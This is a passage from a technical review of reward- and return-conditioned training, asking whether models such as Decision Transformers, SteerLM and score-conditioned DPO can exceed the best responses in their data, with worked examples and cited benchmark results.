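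Conditioning on rewards above a threshold can increase the gain, but too high a threshold can eliminate it. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but tend to give rewards close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably gives about 0.9. A fairly high threshold favours the reliable option, which reaches it much more often than the others do. Raising the threshold further favours the most volatile options, until the average reward falls below that of choosing at random.

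Conditioning may hardly matter when outcomes are noisy and the policy that produced the data is already good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a test in a simulated shop with random demand and perishable stock. Plain imitation earned 96.8% of the best possible return, compared with 97.0% for a simple return-conditioned network and 96.3% for a Decision Transformer. The simple network's gain over imitation is within the margin of error.

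### How well the premises hold

Bayes' rule is not in doubt, so any weakness must lie in the first premise or in how the argument describes the data.

A model that only memorises a finite dataset can do no better than the best recorded response, which is a lower cap than the best supported response. Real networks do not reproduce the records exactly, and their errors can make the result better or worse. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to finite datasets and continuous rewards. It split the gap between the target and the actual return into a small bias and a random error, which can put the return above or below the target. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so four times the data halves it. In the paper's tests, agents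 given a target for safety costs sometimes exceeded it and sometimes stayed well under it.

Step 1 also has a gap, because the loss constrains the model only where a prompt and label occur together in the data. If every recorded attempt at a maths problem failed, the data do not determine what the model should do when given that problem and the label "correct". If the data policy could never solve the problem, Bayes' rule does not determine it either, because the formula divides by P(high | x), which is zero. The model's output then depends on what it learned from other prompts, or from lower labels if the requested one appears nowhere in the data. The argument therefore sets no limit in these cases.

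Imperfect fitting matters a lot. On maths problems with checkable answers, an ideal model conditioned on "correct" would be right every time on any problem that the data policy solves even once in a million attempts, because every response with that label is correct. Real models fall far short of this. Even with a wholly positive judgement in its input, the model that Luo and colleagues trained missed nearly a third of the MATH500 problems. The test problems were new to it, and a positive judgement is not quite the same as a correct answer, but the gap is still large.

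Luo and colleagues point out that feedback exists only for a finished response, so the model cannot use it directly to choose the next token. It has to predict, from the first few words of a solution, which continuations will turn out to be correct. For a hard problem, making this prediction accurately may be as difficult as solving the problem. Poor predictions can therefore leave a conditioned model far short of the best response within the support of its training data.

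Could a badly fitted model exceed the ideal one? Russo gives a limit for labels that mark success or failure. If the model's loss on successful responses is Δ above the minimum, its success rate differs from the ideal model's by at most

$$\sqrt{\Delta/2}$$

An excess loss of 0.02 allows the success rate to differ by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. But Δ is summed over all the tokens in a response. At an excess of 0.002 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a Δ of 2, and the bound allows any success rate from 0 to 100%. A model can therefore have a per-token loss very close to the minimum and still behave quite differently from the ideal on long responses. Random errors will mostly make a good response worse, but errors that reflect something the model learned elsewhere could make it better.

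Pretraining is one source of such knowledge. Developers usually begin with a model pretrained on a huge amount of text, and this model may assign good responses a higher probability than the data policy does. Suppose people wrote the labelled responses and would give D once in a thousand attempts, while the pretrained model would give it once in twenty. Brief training on 100 human responses would not necessarily remove that advantage. It would disappear with unlimited data and perfect fitting, since the loss has the same minimum wherever training starts. Luo and colleagues used the same model to generate the responses and to begin training, so their model started with no such advantage over the data policy.

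Finally, the argument assumes a fixed dataset. After one round with the top-fifth label, D's probability is 0.5%, so 100 new responses have about a 39% chance of including it, up from 9.5%. The support has not changed, but over repeated rounds a response too rare to be recorded at first can become common enough to learn from.

### Reinforcement learning has the same optimum

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same support limit that the argument treats as a weakness of conditioning. For one choice of reward, the two methods also have the same ideal solution.

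Fan derives the best possible policy for the usual RLHF objective, in which β sets the strength of the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy also reweights the reference model's probabilities, multiplying each by a factor that grows with the reward, so a probability of zero stays zero.

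Now let the reference model be the data policy, set β to 1 and let the reward be log P(high | x, y), the logarithm of the response's chance of a high label. The exponential cancels the logarithm, and the formula becomes P(y | x) · P(high | x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) equals P(high | x). This is the distribution in step 2. Luo and colleagues prove the equivalence for verbal feedback. It also follows from rewriting the objective:

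$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log P(\mathrm{high}\mid x,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log P(\mathrm{high}\mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,\mathrm{high})\right)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the second term is zero, which happens when the policy matches the conditional distribution. In the running example with the top-fifth label, that policy scores log 0.2, or about −1.6. The score is −3.0 for always giving C and −6.9 for always giving D. Under this objective, D's higher quality does not offset the penalty for moving so far from the data policy.

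In practice RLHF uses the reward itself, not the logarithm of a probability, and developers choose β. The results for the running example differ in degree:

| Ideal policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.335 |
| Conditioned on the top fifth | 0 | 0.75 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.676 |
| KL-penalised, β = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.192 | 0.756 | 0.042 | 0.840 |
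| KL-penalised, β = 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.248 | 0.752 | 0.975 |
| Conditioned on a reward of 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |

A weaker penalty or a narrower label moves the policy towards D, but neither can produce a fifth response. When rewards are noiseless, an ideal conditioned model can reproduce the KL-penalised policies by drawing its target reward at random. To match the row for β = 0.1, it would draw 0.2 about 1% of the time, 0.6 about 19%, 0.9 about 76% and 1.0 about 4%.

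The equivalence holds between ideal solutions, and training may reach neither. Luo and colleagues note that the two methods measure distance from the ideal differently. Conditioning minimises KL(P ‖ π), which heavily penalises a model for missing responses that occur in the data. The reinforcement learning objective minimises KL(π ‖ P), which heavily penalises responses that the ideal policy P would almost never give. A model too limited to match P exactly could therefore learn different policies under the two methods. The methods may also start from different distributions, because RLHF stays close to a reference model while conditioning reweights the data policy, which might be a group of people.

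Without the KL penalty, the objective no longer keeps the policy close to the original model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out, the best policy for reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, however unlikely that response was under the original model. But the search is still limited, because a policy gradient algorithm gets rewards only for responses the model samples.

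There is some evidence that this restricts reinforcement learning in practice. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They drew a set number of samples per problem and recorded whether any was correct. Across the benchmarks, more problems were solved only before training than only after it. Since the number of samples was limited, a model that solved a problem only after training may already have been able to solve it, but with a probability too low for a correct answer to appear in the earlier samples.

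## Better answers through generalisation across prompts

A conditioned model can beat every recorded response to a prompt and still stay within what the data policy could produce, because other prompts teach it what a high label means. Suppose a dataset contains two answers to each of two arithmetic questions, and the reward gives 0.6 for a correct result and 0.4 for showing the working:

| Prompt | Recorded response | Reward |
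|---|---|---|
| What is 15% of 80? | 12 | 0.6 |
| What is 15% of 80? | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 1.0 |
| What is 20% of 45? | 9 | 0.6 |
| What is 20% of 45? | 0.2 × 45 = 8 | 0.4 |

A user then asks the second question with a label of 1.0. That combination never occurs in the data, so the training loss does not determine the answer. On the first question, the label 1.0 goes with visible working and a correct result. A model that has learned this pattern would answer "0.2 × 45 = 9" and earn 1.0. That is higher than the 0.6 of the best recorded answer to that question, but only equal to the highest label in the dataset. The data policy probably also gives the new answer nonzero probability, since whoever wrote the other answers could easily have written it.

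Based on the first question alone, a label of 1.0 might mean only that the response shows its working. The wrong answer "0.2 × 45 = 8" is evidence against this, because it shows its working but has a label of 0.4.

A model may generalise incorrectly. It might repeat the bare answer 9 that it saw in training, or show working that leads to 8. General habits, such as checking a calculation, should carry over between prompts more easily than particular facts. If every recorded answer to a question about tax law is wrong, the model will not learn the right one from good answers about cookery, though it might have learned it in pretraining.

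### Models that outperform their sources

Even without reward labels, a model can do better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without access to the board or the rules. The text contained no ratings or rewards. It gave each game's result only after the moves, so the models could not use it to predict them.

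The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a very low sampling temperature. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and close to 0 it nearly always takes the most probable token. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

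At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator could not have managed this. If k players contribute equally to every position, the ideal model f̂ is the average of the players f₁ to f_k, and its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

At a low temperature, a model that imitates the average of several players mostly plays the move with the highest average probability, which can make it better than any of them. Suppose two players face positions with ten legal moves, one of which is best. The first player always finds the best move in openings and plays at random in endgames, and the second does the reverse. Over an even mix of openings and endgames, each player finds the best move 55% of the time, and so does a model that samples from their average. But in every position that average gives the best move a probability of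 0.55 and each other move only 0.05, so a model that always plays the most probable move always finds the best one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and also that a model can beat a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random.

In the chess experiments, a few positions accounted for much of the gain. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. A vote among them removes scattered errors but keeps the ones that most players share. The researchers think the model capped at 1500 failed because the moves in its dataset were less varied. They add that removing errors is not evidence that a model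 can find solutions a human expert could not.

The successful models exceeded the average skill of their best contributor. That level is above the average of the data, but it can be far below the best recorded response. Each move that wins the vote is one the players already make often. A whole game can still be new, because a player rated 1000 may almost never make forty moves in a row without a blunder.

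Voting can also lower the average reward. In the running example with responses A to D, the data policy produces A 70% of the time, so always choosing the most common response would reduce the average reward from 0.335 to 0.2. With the top-fifth label, the most common response is B, which earns 0.6, while ordinary sampling with the same label averages 0.68. Voting selects the best response only when that response is already the most common, which it usually isn't on hard problems, whereas a narrow enough reward label can select a rare response such as D.

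### Denoising, selection and generalisation

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call the effect in the chess study "skill denoising" and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so that the models could not have learned the facts in pretraining.

In the denoising experiment, each expert got the same fraction of the facts right and made independent errors on the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts who each got 20% right answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

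Selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of chemical ones, and a chemist the reverse. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture is right 74% of the time in both fields, even at a temperature of 1. Either expert alone would average 50% across the two. The chess players' average could not beat the best player because every player contributed equally to every position, and selection drops that assumption. For two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if

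$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\right] > 0$$

Here r_x is an expert's average reward on question x, and g is the expert's share of the text about it. In other words, the better expert on a question has to write more of the text about it. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects.

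Skill generalisation concerns questions that no single contributor could answer. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which river runs through that town. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts of this kind, along with 80,000 two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps. They then asked two-step questions whose steps belonged to different experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for guesses based on which words tend to occur together. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%.

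This goes further than the chess result. The experts never answered these questions, so the data contain no best response for the model to match, and Bayes' rule sets no limit. But the model still got most of the questions wrong when it answered directly.

None of these experiments used a reward label. Denoising and combining facts do not need one. Selection needs some clue about who is right, and in the experiments this came from how much each expert wrote about a subject. That clue fails when most of the writers on a subject share a misconception. A reward label can replace it. If nine writers give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, a model conditioned on "correct" can learn to follow the one who is right. The arithmetic example also depends on a label, because the model carries the meaning of a high score from one question to the other.

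### Stitching

Stitching is a more demanding way of combining data. For example, two recorded sequences of actions might start in the same place and pass through the same halfway point. The first earns 5 points before halfway and 2 after it, for a total of 7. The second earns 1 and then 5, for a total of 6. An agent that followed the first sequence to halfway and then switched to the second would earn 10.

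Ordinary return conditioning does not reliably exceed the best recorded sequence. If that sequence earned 5 and then 2, a Decision Transformer given a target of 7 takes the action that earned 5. The program then reduces the target to 2, and at the halfway point the model takes the action that earned 2, reproducing the recorded sequence. A target of 10 would not reliably help, because no recorded sequence starts with that target and the outcome would depend on how the network generalises.

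*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the usual rule that the target falls by the reward received. Instead, at every step, it sets the target to the highest total that any recorded sequence earned from the current state onwards. At the halfway point that total is 5, so the agent takes the action that earned 5 and finishes with 10. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that a policy with these targets does at least as well as any policy that follows the usual rule.

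The paper introduces the problem by stating that return conditioning cannot outperform the policy that generated the data. This is too strong, because conditioning often beats that policy's average return. The paper's argument is about beating the best recorded sequence, which is much harder.

The method can also miss the best combination. If the first sequence had earned 5 and then nothing, its total would be lower than the second sequence's 6. The agent would begin with the action worth 1 and finish with 6, although 10 was still possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that an extended version, which looks several steps ahead, can find the best policy within the data. Earlier theory guaranteed this only for dynamic programming. In an unpredictable environment, the highest recorded total may also be due to luck, like response Q's score of 1.0.

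In a simple maze, the researchers recorded some paths from the left-hand side to the goal and others that went up from the bottom without reaching it. Their agent got from the bottom to the goal, which none of the recorded paths had done. To succeed, the method had to estimate the highest recorded total reward closely. When only 1% of the paths reached the goal, aiming at the 90th percentile of recorded totals failed, while aiming at the 99th succeeded.

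The benchmark results are less impressive. On nine datasets from simulated robots, the new method scored a total of 602, compared with 491, 503 and 524 for plain return conditioning with three fixed targets. But plain conditioning totals about 587 with the best of those three targets for each dataset, so most of the gain could come from choosing a suitable target and only a little from stitching. Adding the method to a Decision Transformer raised its total from 673 to 688, while a transformer that also used dynamic programming scored 808. Plain conditioning and the new method both scored below 1 in two medium-sized mazes, compared with more than 50 in small mazes.

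### Stitching a single answer and a long task

Sequences can join only where they reach the same state. For a language model writing an answer, the state is the prompt and everything written so far, so two answers to the same prompt share no state after their first different token. For example, one solution to a maths problem might set up the right equation but make an arithmetic slip, while another solves the wrong equation correctly. Once the solutions differ, they have no shared state where the first one's setup could join the second one's arithmetic.

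Dynamic programming could not combine them either if it relied on exact matching. Recorded texts would then branch and never rejoin, so it would find the best recorded text and nothing better. Both methods need a network that treats "a correct equation, not yet solved" as much the same situation whatever the wording. Stitching within an answer is then a case of generalisation, and solutions to other problems can help as much as solutions to this one. The combined solution may also have been in the data policy's support already, if the policy gave each of its tokens some probability. So stitching can take a model past the best recorded answer to a prompt, but does not by itself take it past the best answer in the policy's support.

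A single label for a whole answer makes this harder to learn. Both flawed solutions end with a wrong result, so both are labelled "incorrect", and the label does not distinguish the good half from the bad half. With labels on shorter pieces of text, a good sentence in a bad document still counts as good. Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence or line and found that this worked much better than one label per document.

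An agent that acts over many turns has more opportunities to exceed its training data, because it can reach the same state by different routes. Two coding sessions might arrive at identical project files through different transcripts. If one got there quickly but then broke the program, and the other got there slowly but finished the job, a good agent would combine the quick start with the successful finish. A developer could encourage this by resetting the target after each turn to the best result that any session achieved from the same files. But the model usually conditions on the transcript as well as the files, so it may treat identical files with different transcripts as different situations. Somebody also has to decide which differences matter, since a failed approach recorded in the transcript may be useful information or a distraction.

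### Conditioning from the start of pretraining

Language-model experiments with one round of conditioning mostly measure the average quality of the output. Korbak and colleagues pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three tasks were to write text without toxic language, text without personal information, and Python code that follows a style guide. The researchers compared conditioning with ordinary imitation, with discarding low-scoring documents, and with three other ways of using the scores. Conditioning gave the lowest average penalty on the first two tasks, while discarding documents did slightly better on the third.

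Labels helped more when the model trained with them from the beginning. On personal information, the average penalty was 0.0013 for a model trained with labels throughout and 0.0018 for one that started using them halfway through training. Because the model also had to generate a label before each segment of text, the researchers set the probability of the "bad" token to zero during sampling. For Python, they let the model write "good" tokens before each new line and removed them afterwards.

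The reward-conditioned model got better style scores than the model trained by ordinary imitation, but it solved fewer problems on a test that runs the generated code.

These comparisons all use averages, but conditioning also reduced the worst outputs. The best outputs had little room to improve because a sentence with no toxic language or personal information already has close to the best possible score, and ordinary web text contains a huge number of such sentences. These tasks can therefore show that a model avoids faults, but not that it exceeds the best of its data.

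### SteerLM and RLHF

In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues used SteerLM, a method that conditions a model on several quality scores. They fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same conversations with and without the scores in the input. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. The average grade was 6.29 without the scores and 7.54 with them. A model trained with RLHF got 7.21 and needed about five times as much computation. In a blind comparison by 12 volunteers, SteerLM won 62.9% of the time against the RLHF model.

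The RLHF model learned from a different preference dataset, so its lower grade could be due to the data as easily as the method. The comparison with and without scores is cleaner because it used the same conversations. However, the answers averaged about 1,190 characters with the scores and 600 without, and people often prefer longer answers. When the researchers left out the verbosity score, the average grade was 7.07 and the answers were only slightly shorter than with all the scores, so length alone probably does not explain the improvement.

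Neither comparison shows whether the model exceeded its best data. The conversations averaged 2.57 out of 4 for quality, so a model that only matched the better half of them would also have beaten one that imitated them all. The test questions were new, so there were no recorded answers to compare with. The researchers could have tested this directly, because they had collected four rated responses to each prompt in another part of the project. They could have kept some of those prompts out of training, sampled four new responses to each, conditioned on the highest scores, and asked annotators to compare the best new response with the best recorded one.

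SteerLM's scores suit learning across prompts. Its reward model is trained on fixed-scale ratings rather than comparisons between responses, so a 4 should mean about the same on every prompt.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, identified a fault in the original method: nothing in the training checks whether the model's own responses have the scores that the user requested. SteerLM 2.0 adds such a check. The model writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model estimates the chance that each response has the requested scores, a. Each response y_i then gets a weight:

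$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

P(y_i | x) comes from a model without labels, and Q′ is the SteerLM model that generated the samples. A response gets a large weight if it fits the request but the SteerLM model produces it too rarely. Further training moves the model's probabilities towards these weights. The numerator is the same as the one in Bayes' rule in the support argument. SteerLM 2.0 therefore brings a badly fitted model closer to the ideal conditional distribution, but has no term that would push it past that distribution. It also uses fresh samples, so it is no longer one-round conditioning.

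The results with a newer model, Llama 3 70B, were mixed:

| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversations, no labels | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, after two rounds | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 |

MT Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard all report averages. On the last two, a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. SteerLM led only on MT Bench, which the researchers also used to choose which version of each model to keep. It did slightly worse than the model without labels on the other two, although the differences on Arena Hard are well within the margin of error.

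The gain was larger on data of uneven quality. SteerLM raised the MT Bench grade by 0.21 on the conversations behind the table, most of which came from strong language models. On a crowdsourced dataset of very uneven quality, it raised the grade by 0.69, from 6.75 to 7.44. We would expect this difference if the labels mainly help a model avoid the worse part of its data. If they let a model exceed its best data, they should still help when nearly all the data are good. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that already scores 7.96 out of 10 has less room to improve.

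### Adding labels to preference data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, point out that this ignores how good the responses are. DPO trains the model to avoid a response that scores 8 if it was paired with one that scores 9, and to favour a response that scores 1 if it was paired with one that scores 0.

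Their remedy puts a requested score g in the input and defines a new reward for a response with score r:

$$R(x, y, g) = -\,(g - r(x,y))^2$$

Each pair of responses then appears twice in the training data, with a different target score each time. If the two responses scored 8 and 9, the one that scored 9 is treated as better when the input specifies a 9, and the other is treated as better when the input specifies an 8. At test time the input specifies a 10. The dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated responses from 1 to 10, and high scores were rare. For a prompt whose recorded responses scored only 8 and 9, the model has to generalise from other prompts to produce a response that would score 10.

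On AlpacaEval 2.0, Alibaba's open model Qwen2-7B had a win rate of 20.9% before DPO, 21.5% after ordinary DPO and 31.2% after DPO with requested scores. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 49.2%, 50.7% and 59.3%. The method doubles the number of training pairs, but even with half the original data it reached 29.6% for Qwen and 53.1% for Gemma, still above ordinary DPO on the full dataset.

Accuracy changed much less. Across six benchmarks with known answers, the requested scores changed each of five models' average accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary DPO. Four models improved slightly and one got slightly worse. On school maths problems, Qwen rose from 78.2% to 81.1%, but Mistral fell from 53.2% to 51.9%. The models learned more from the labels about what a judge prefers than about getting answers right.

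These experiments again compare average performance on new prompts, and none compares the model's responses with the best recorded ones. They give some evidence that poor training signals wasted good data. On test prompts, ordinary DPO sharply lowered the probability of rejected responses that had scored above 5, and conditioning on the requested scores prevented most of that drop.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that their method approaches the optimal policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. But their bound contains the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference model. If the best responses have zero probability under the reference model, that term is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Like the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, it guarantees success only where the starting distribution already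 covers the good responses.

### Conditional pretraining in 2026

*Introspective X Training* (2026) puts richer labels into pretraining. It places one of five quality levels or a written critique before each document. The loss covers the label as well as the document, whereas Chain of Hindsight's loss excluded its ratings. A critique can explain a rating, and a reason such as "states a conclusion without evidence" may apply to documents on any subject.

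Castillo and colleagues tested how firmly labels control a model when other text in the input conflicts with them. This matters for generalisation across prompts because a model tends to give another poor answer to a prompt whose recorded answers were all poor, and a high label has to overcome that tendency. During pretraining, they spliced unrelated passages together so that the preceding text poorly predicted what came next and the model had to rely on the labels. They then let an automated attacker add text designed to cancel the requested content. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its score for expressing that content, while Qwen2.5-3B, which received the request as an ordinary instruction, kept 26%.

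The labels in this experiment described content, such as the topic of a passage, so the results do not test any of the four thresholds. Nobody has shown that quality labels trained this way would work as well. Content is also easier to request than quality, since a model can write about a named topic without being able to solve the problem it was given. The model did slightly worse on general benchmarks than a similar model with ordinary pretraining, which the researchers attribute to repeating the same data many times.

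## Asking for a reward above the range of the data

With a numeric label, a user can ask for a reward higher than any in the dataset. Suppose the data in the running example contain only A, B and C, labelled 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the user asks for 1.0. No training example has that label, so two models could have the same training loss even if one answers with D and the other with gibberish.

A real network's behaviour depends on how it generalises from the labels it has seen. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) distinguish three outcomes. The model may follow the trend, so that a higher request brings a higher reward. It may level off, giving C or something equally good however high the request. Or it may break down and do worse than it would with a request of 0.9. They consider the first outcome hard or even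 impossible to achieve when the data are poor, and they found that many models break down.

A model that levels off at the best recorded total can also fail to learn which action could lead to a higher one. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) describes a two-step task in which the best possible total is 2, but the recorded sequences from the starting state earned only 1. The two first actions are equally common in those sequences, so a model that treats a request for 2 as a request for 1 picks each action half the time.

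### What each kind of label allows

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) used a similar form of quantile tokens for dialogue. No quantile token stands for a reward level above the top group in the training data. A developer could add one, but no training example would contain it, so it would have no learned meaning.

Users can ask for a numeric score higher than any in the training data. A Decision Transformer multiplies the target return by a learned vector, so a target of 120 moves the input further in the direction that already separates 100 from 80, giving the network a trend to continue. But the model then rescales the result to a standard size, so later layers receive almost the same input for all very large targets. This may be one reason performance levels off as the target rises. A language model usually receives the score as text. If its training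 labels went up to 9, its response to a 10 would depend on what it had learned about numbers and ratings in pretraining.

Verbal labels have no top value. If some answers in the training data were labeled "rigorous" and others "easy to follow", a user can ask for both qualities, even if no answer received both labels. The model was trained on each label separately, though the two qualities may conflict.

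A label can also describe a change in reward instead of a level. Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, trained a model to make small edits to a text or protein sequence, with a tag for "increase" or "decrease". However good the sequence already is, "increase" is still a tag the model saw in training, so the user can apply it repeatedly. The sequence itself may eventually become unlike anything in the training data.

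### Target returns in games and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues gave their Decision Transformers a wide range of target returns and plotted the average return that each target produced. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and matched almost perfectly on the game Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On some other tasks, the achieved return levelled off as the target rose. On the Atari game Seaquest, the model could respond to targets above the highest return in its dataset, which the researchers took as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate.

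Seaquest is an exception to a strict cap, but at a very low level of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, the model scored 2.5 and plain imitation scored 2.1. The dataset was a 1% sample of a learning agent's experience, so its best episode probably left a lot of room for improvement. Points in Seaquest also accumulate from many small successes, so a model could beat the best recorded score by playing ordinary good moves for longer than any recorded episode did, much as the chess models gained by avoiding blunders. The sweep of targets does not show whether the model did this or found something new.

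Elsewhere, setting a high target often had much the same effect as training on only the best recorded play. Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate the 10% of the data with the highest episode returns. Across eight robot datasets, this imitation model averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. On the much smaller Atari datasets, the Decision Transformer did far better, scoring 267.5 on Breakout against the imitation model's 28.5. The weaker episodes helped it learn the game, even though it was given only high targets at test time.

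### Models that ignore the request

Some models break down above the range while others hold steady. On the Walker robot, Nguyen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with a version of RvS, a simple network that receives the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. With good data, both handled targets above the dataset's maximum. When most of the recorded episodes had low returns, the RvS network's performance dropped sharply a little past the maximum, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed.

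They suspected that the Decision Transformer was stable because its attention layers, which weigh the parts of the input against one another, can give an unfamiliar return almost no weight. To test this, they merged each return with the state beside it into a single input, so that the network could no longer ignore the return while using the state. The altered model's performance depended strongly on the target return and degraded quickly once the target was outside the data's range.

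Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, saw the same weak response to the target return as a fault. A developer of a video game or teaching tool may want an agent of a chosen strength, which a model that hardly responds to its target cannot provide. Their design adds attention over the returns alone, and it brought achieved returns closer to the requested ones. A weak response to the target protects a model from strange requests, but it also prevents a high target from lifting the model above its data.

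Nguyen and colleagues' remedy also avoids extrapolation. They sample high-return episodes more often during training. For networks like RvS, they also take the best few per cent of episodes, raise their labels above the dataset's maximum by a random amount, and train the model to repeat the recorded actions under these inflated labels. The model learns to respond to targets above the dataset's maximum with the best behaviour in its training data. Scores on the robot tasks rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer, without hand-tuning the target. A developer could do the same with a language model by giving some of its best training responses a label of 11 on a 10-point scale.

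### Closing the gap between request and result

Another approach is to check each action before taking it. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the highest-return episodes from two robot datasets, then asked for returns near and above the highest that remained. The Decision Transformer often missed its targets. Their method, Doctor, samples several targets close to the requested return and generates an action for each. A value function, a network trained to estimate the return that will follow an action, then evaluates each candidate, and the agent takes the one whose estimated return is closest to the request.

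Let g be the target, Q* the true value of an action and a* the action chosen. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, and the closest candidate's true value is a distance ρ from the target, then

$$|g - Q^*(a^*)| \;\le\; \rho + 2\varepsilon$$

Drawing more candidates can reduce ρ but not ε. If the target is higher than every candidate's value, the method tries to pick the best candidate, and ρ is the remaining distance between that candidate's value and the target. A checker can therefore identify a better action only if the generator produces one.

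On three robot datasets, checking reduced the average gap between requested and achieved scores from 26.2 to 16.2, from 12.9 to 10.4 and from 28.6 to 12.0. Low targets can be difficult too. In a simple maze, where the agent earns more the closer it stays to the goal, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, build the check into training. Their method, Q-Align, shifts the requested return up or down by a random amount and looks at how the model's action changes. If the request goes up but the value function gives the new action a lower value, the loss adds a penalty, and likewise in the other direction. They compared it with the Decision Transformer and with QT and QCS, two methods that use a value function to push the model towards high-value actions. The gap below is the root-mean-square difference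 between requested and achieved scores, where a score of 100 is expert level:

| Method | Average gap over nine datasets | Total score when asked for high returns |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 685 |
| QT | 34.2 | 809 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 812 |
| Q-Align | 9.0 | 857 |

QT and QCS scored much higher than the Decision Transformer, but the rewards they earned matched the requested rewards less closely, because both methods favor high-value actions whatever the target.

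Yang and Zhang also found that the Decision Transformer hardly responded to its target on HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues had reported an almost perfect match. The range of targets could explain part of the disagreement. If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that meets every target up to a score of c and then levels off has a gap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(100-c)^3}{300}}$$

On the HalfCheetah dataset that Chen and colleagues used for their sweep, the Decision Transformer scores 36.6 when given high targets. The formula gives a gap of 29.1 for a model that meets every target up to that score. A model that scored 36.6 whatever its target would have a gap of 31.8. The measured gap was 30.9, which does little to separate the two. Q-Align reached 57.1 on the same data, for which the formula gives a gap of 16.2. Its measured gap was 17.8, which suggests that it followed its targets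 fairly well up to its own limit and then also levelled off, at a higher score.

In theory, as the target grows, the Q-Align policy approaches one that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. With large enough shifts in the target during training, it converges to the best policy within the data's support. So the data still have to cover the good actions, as in the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues.

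### A better action that nobody recorded

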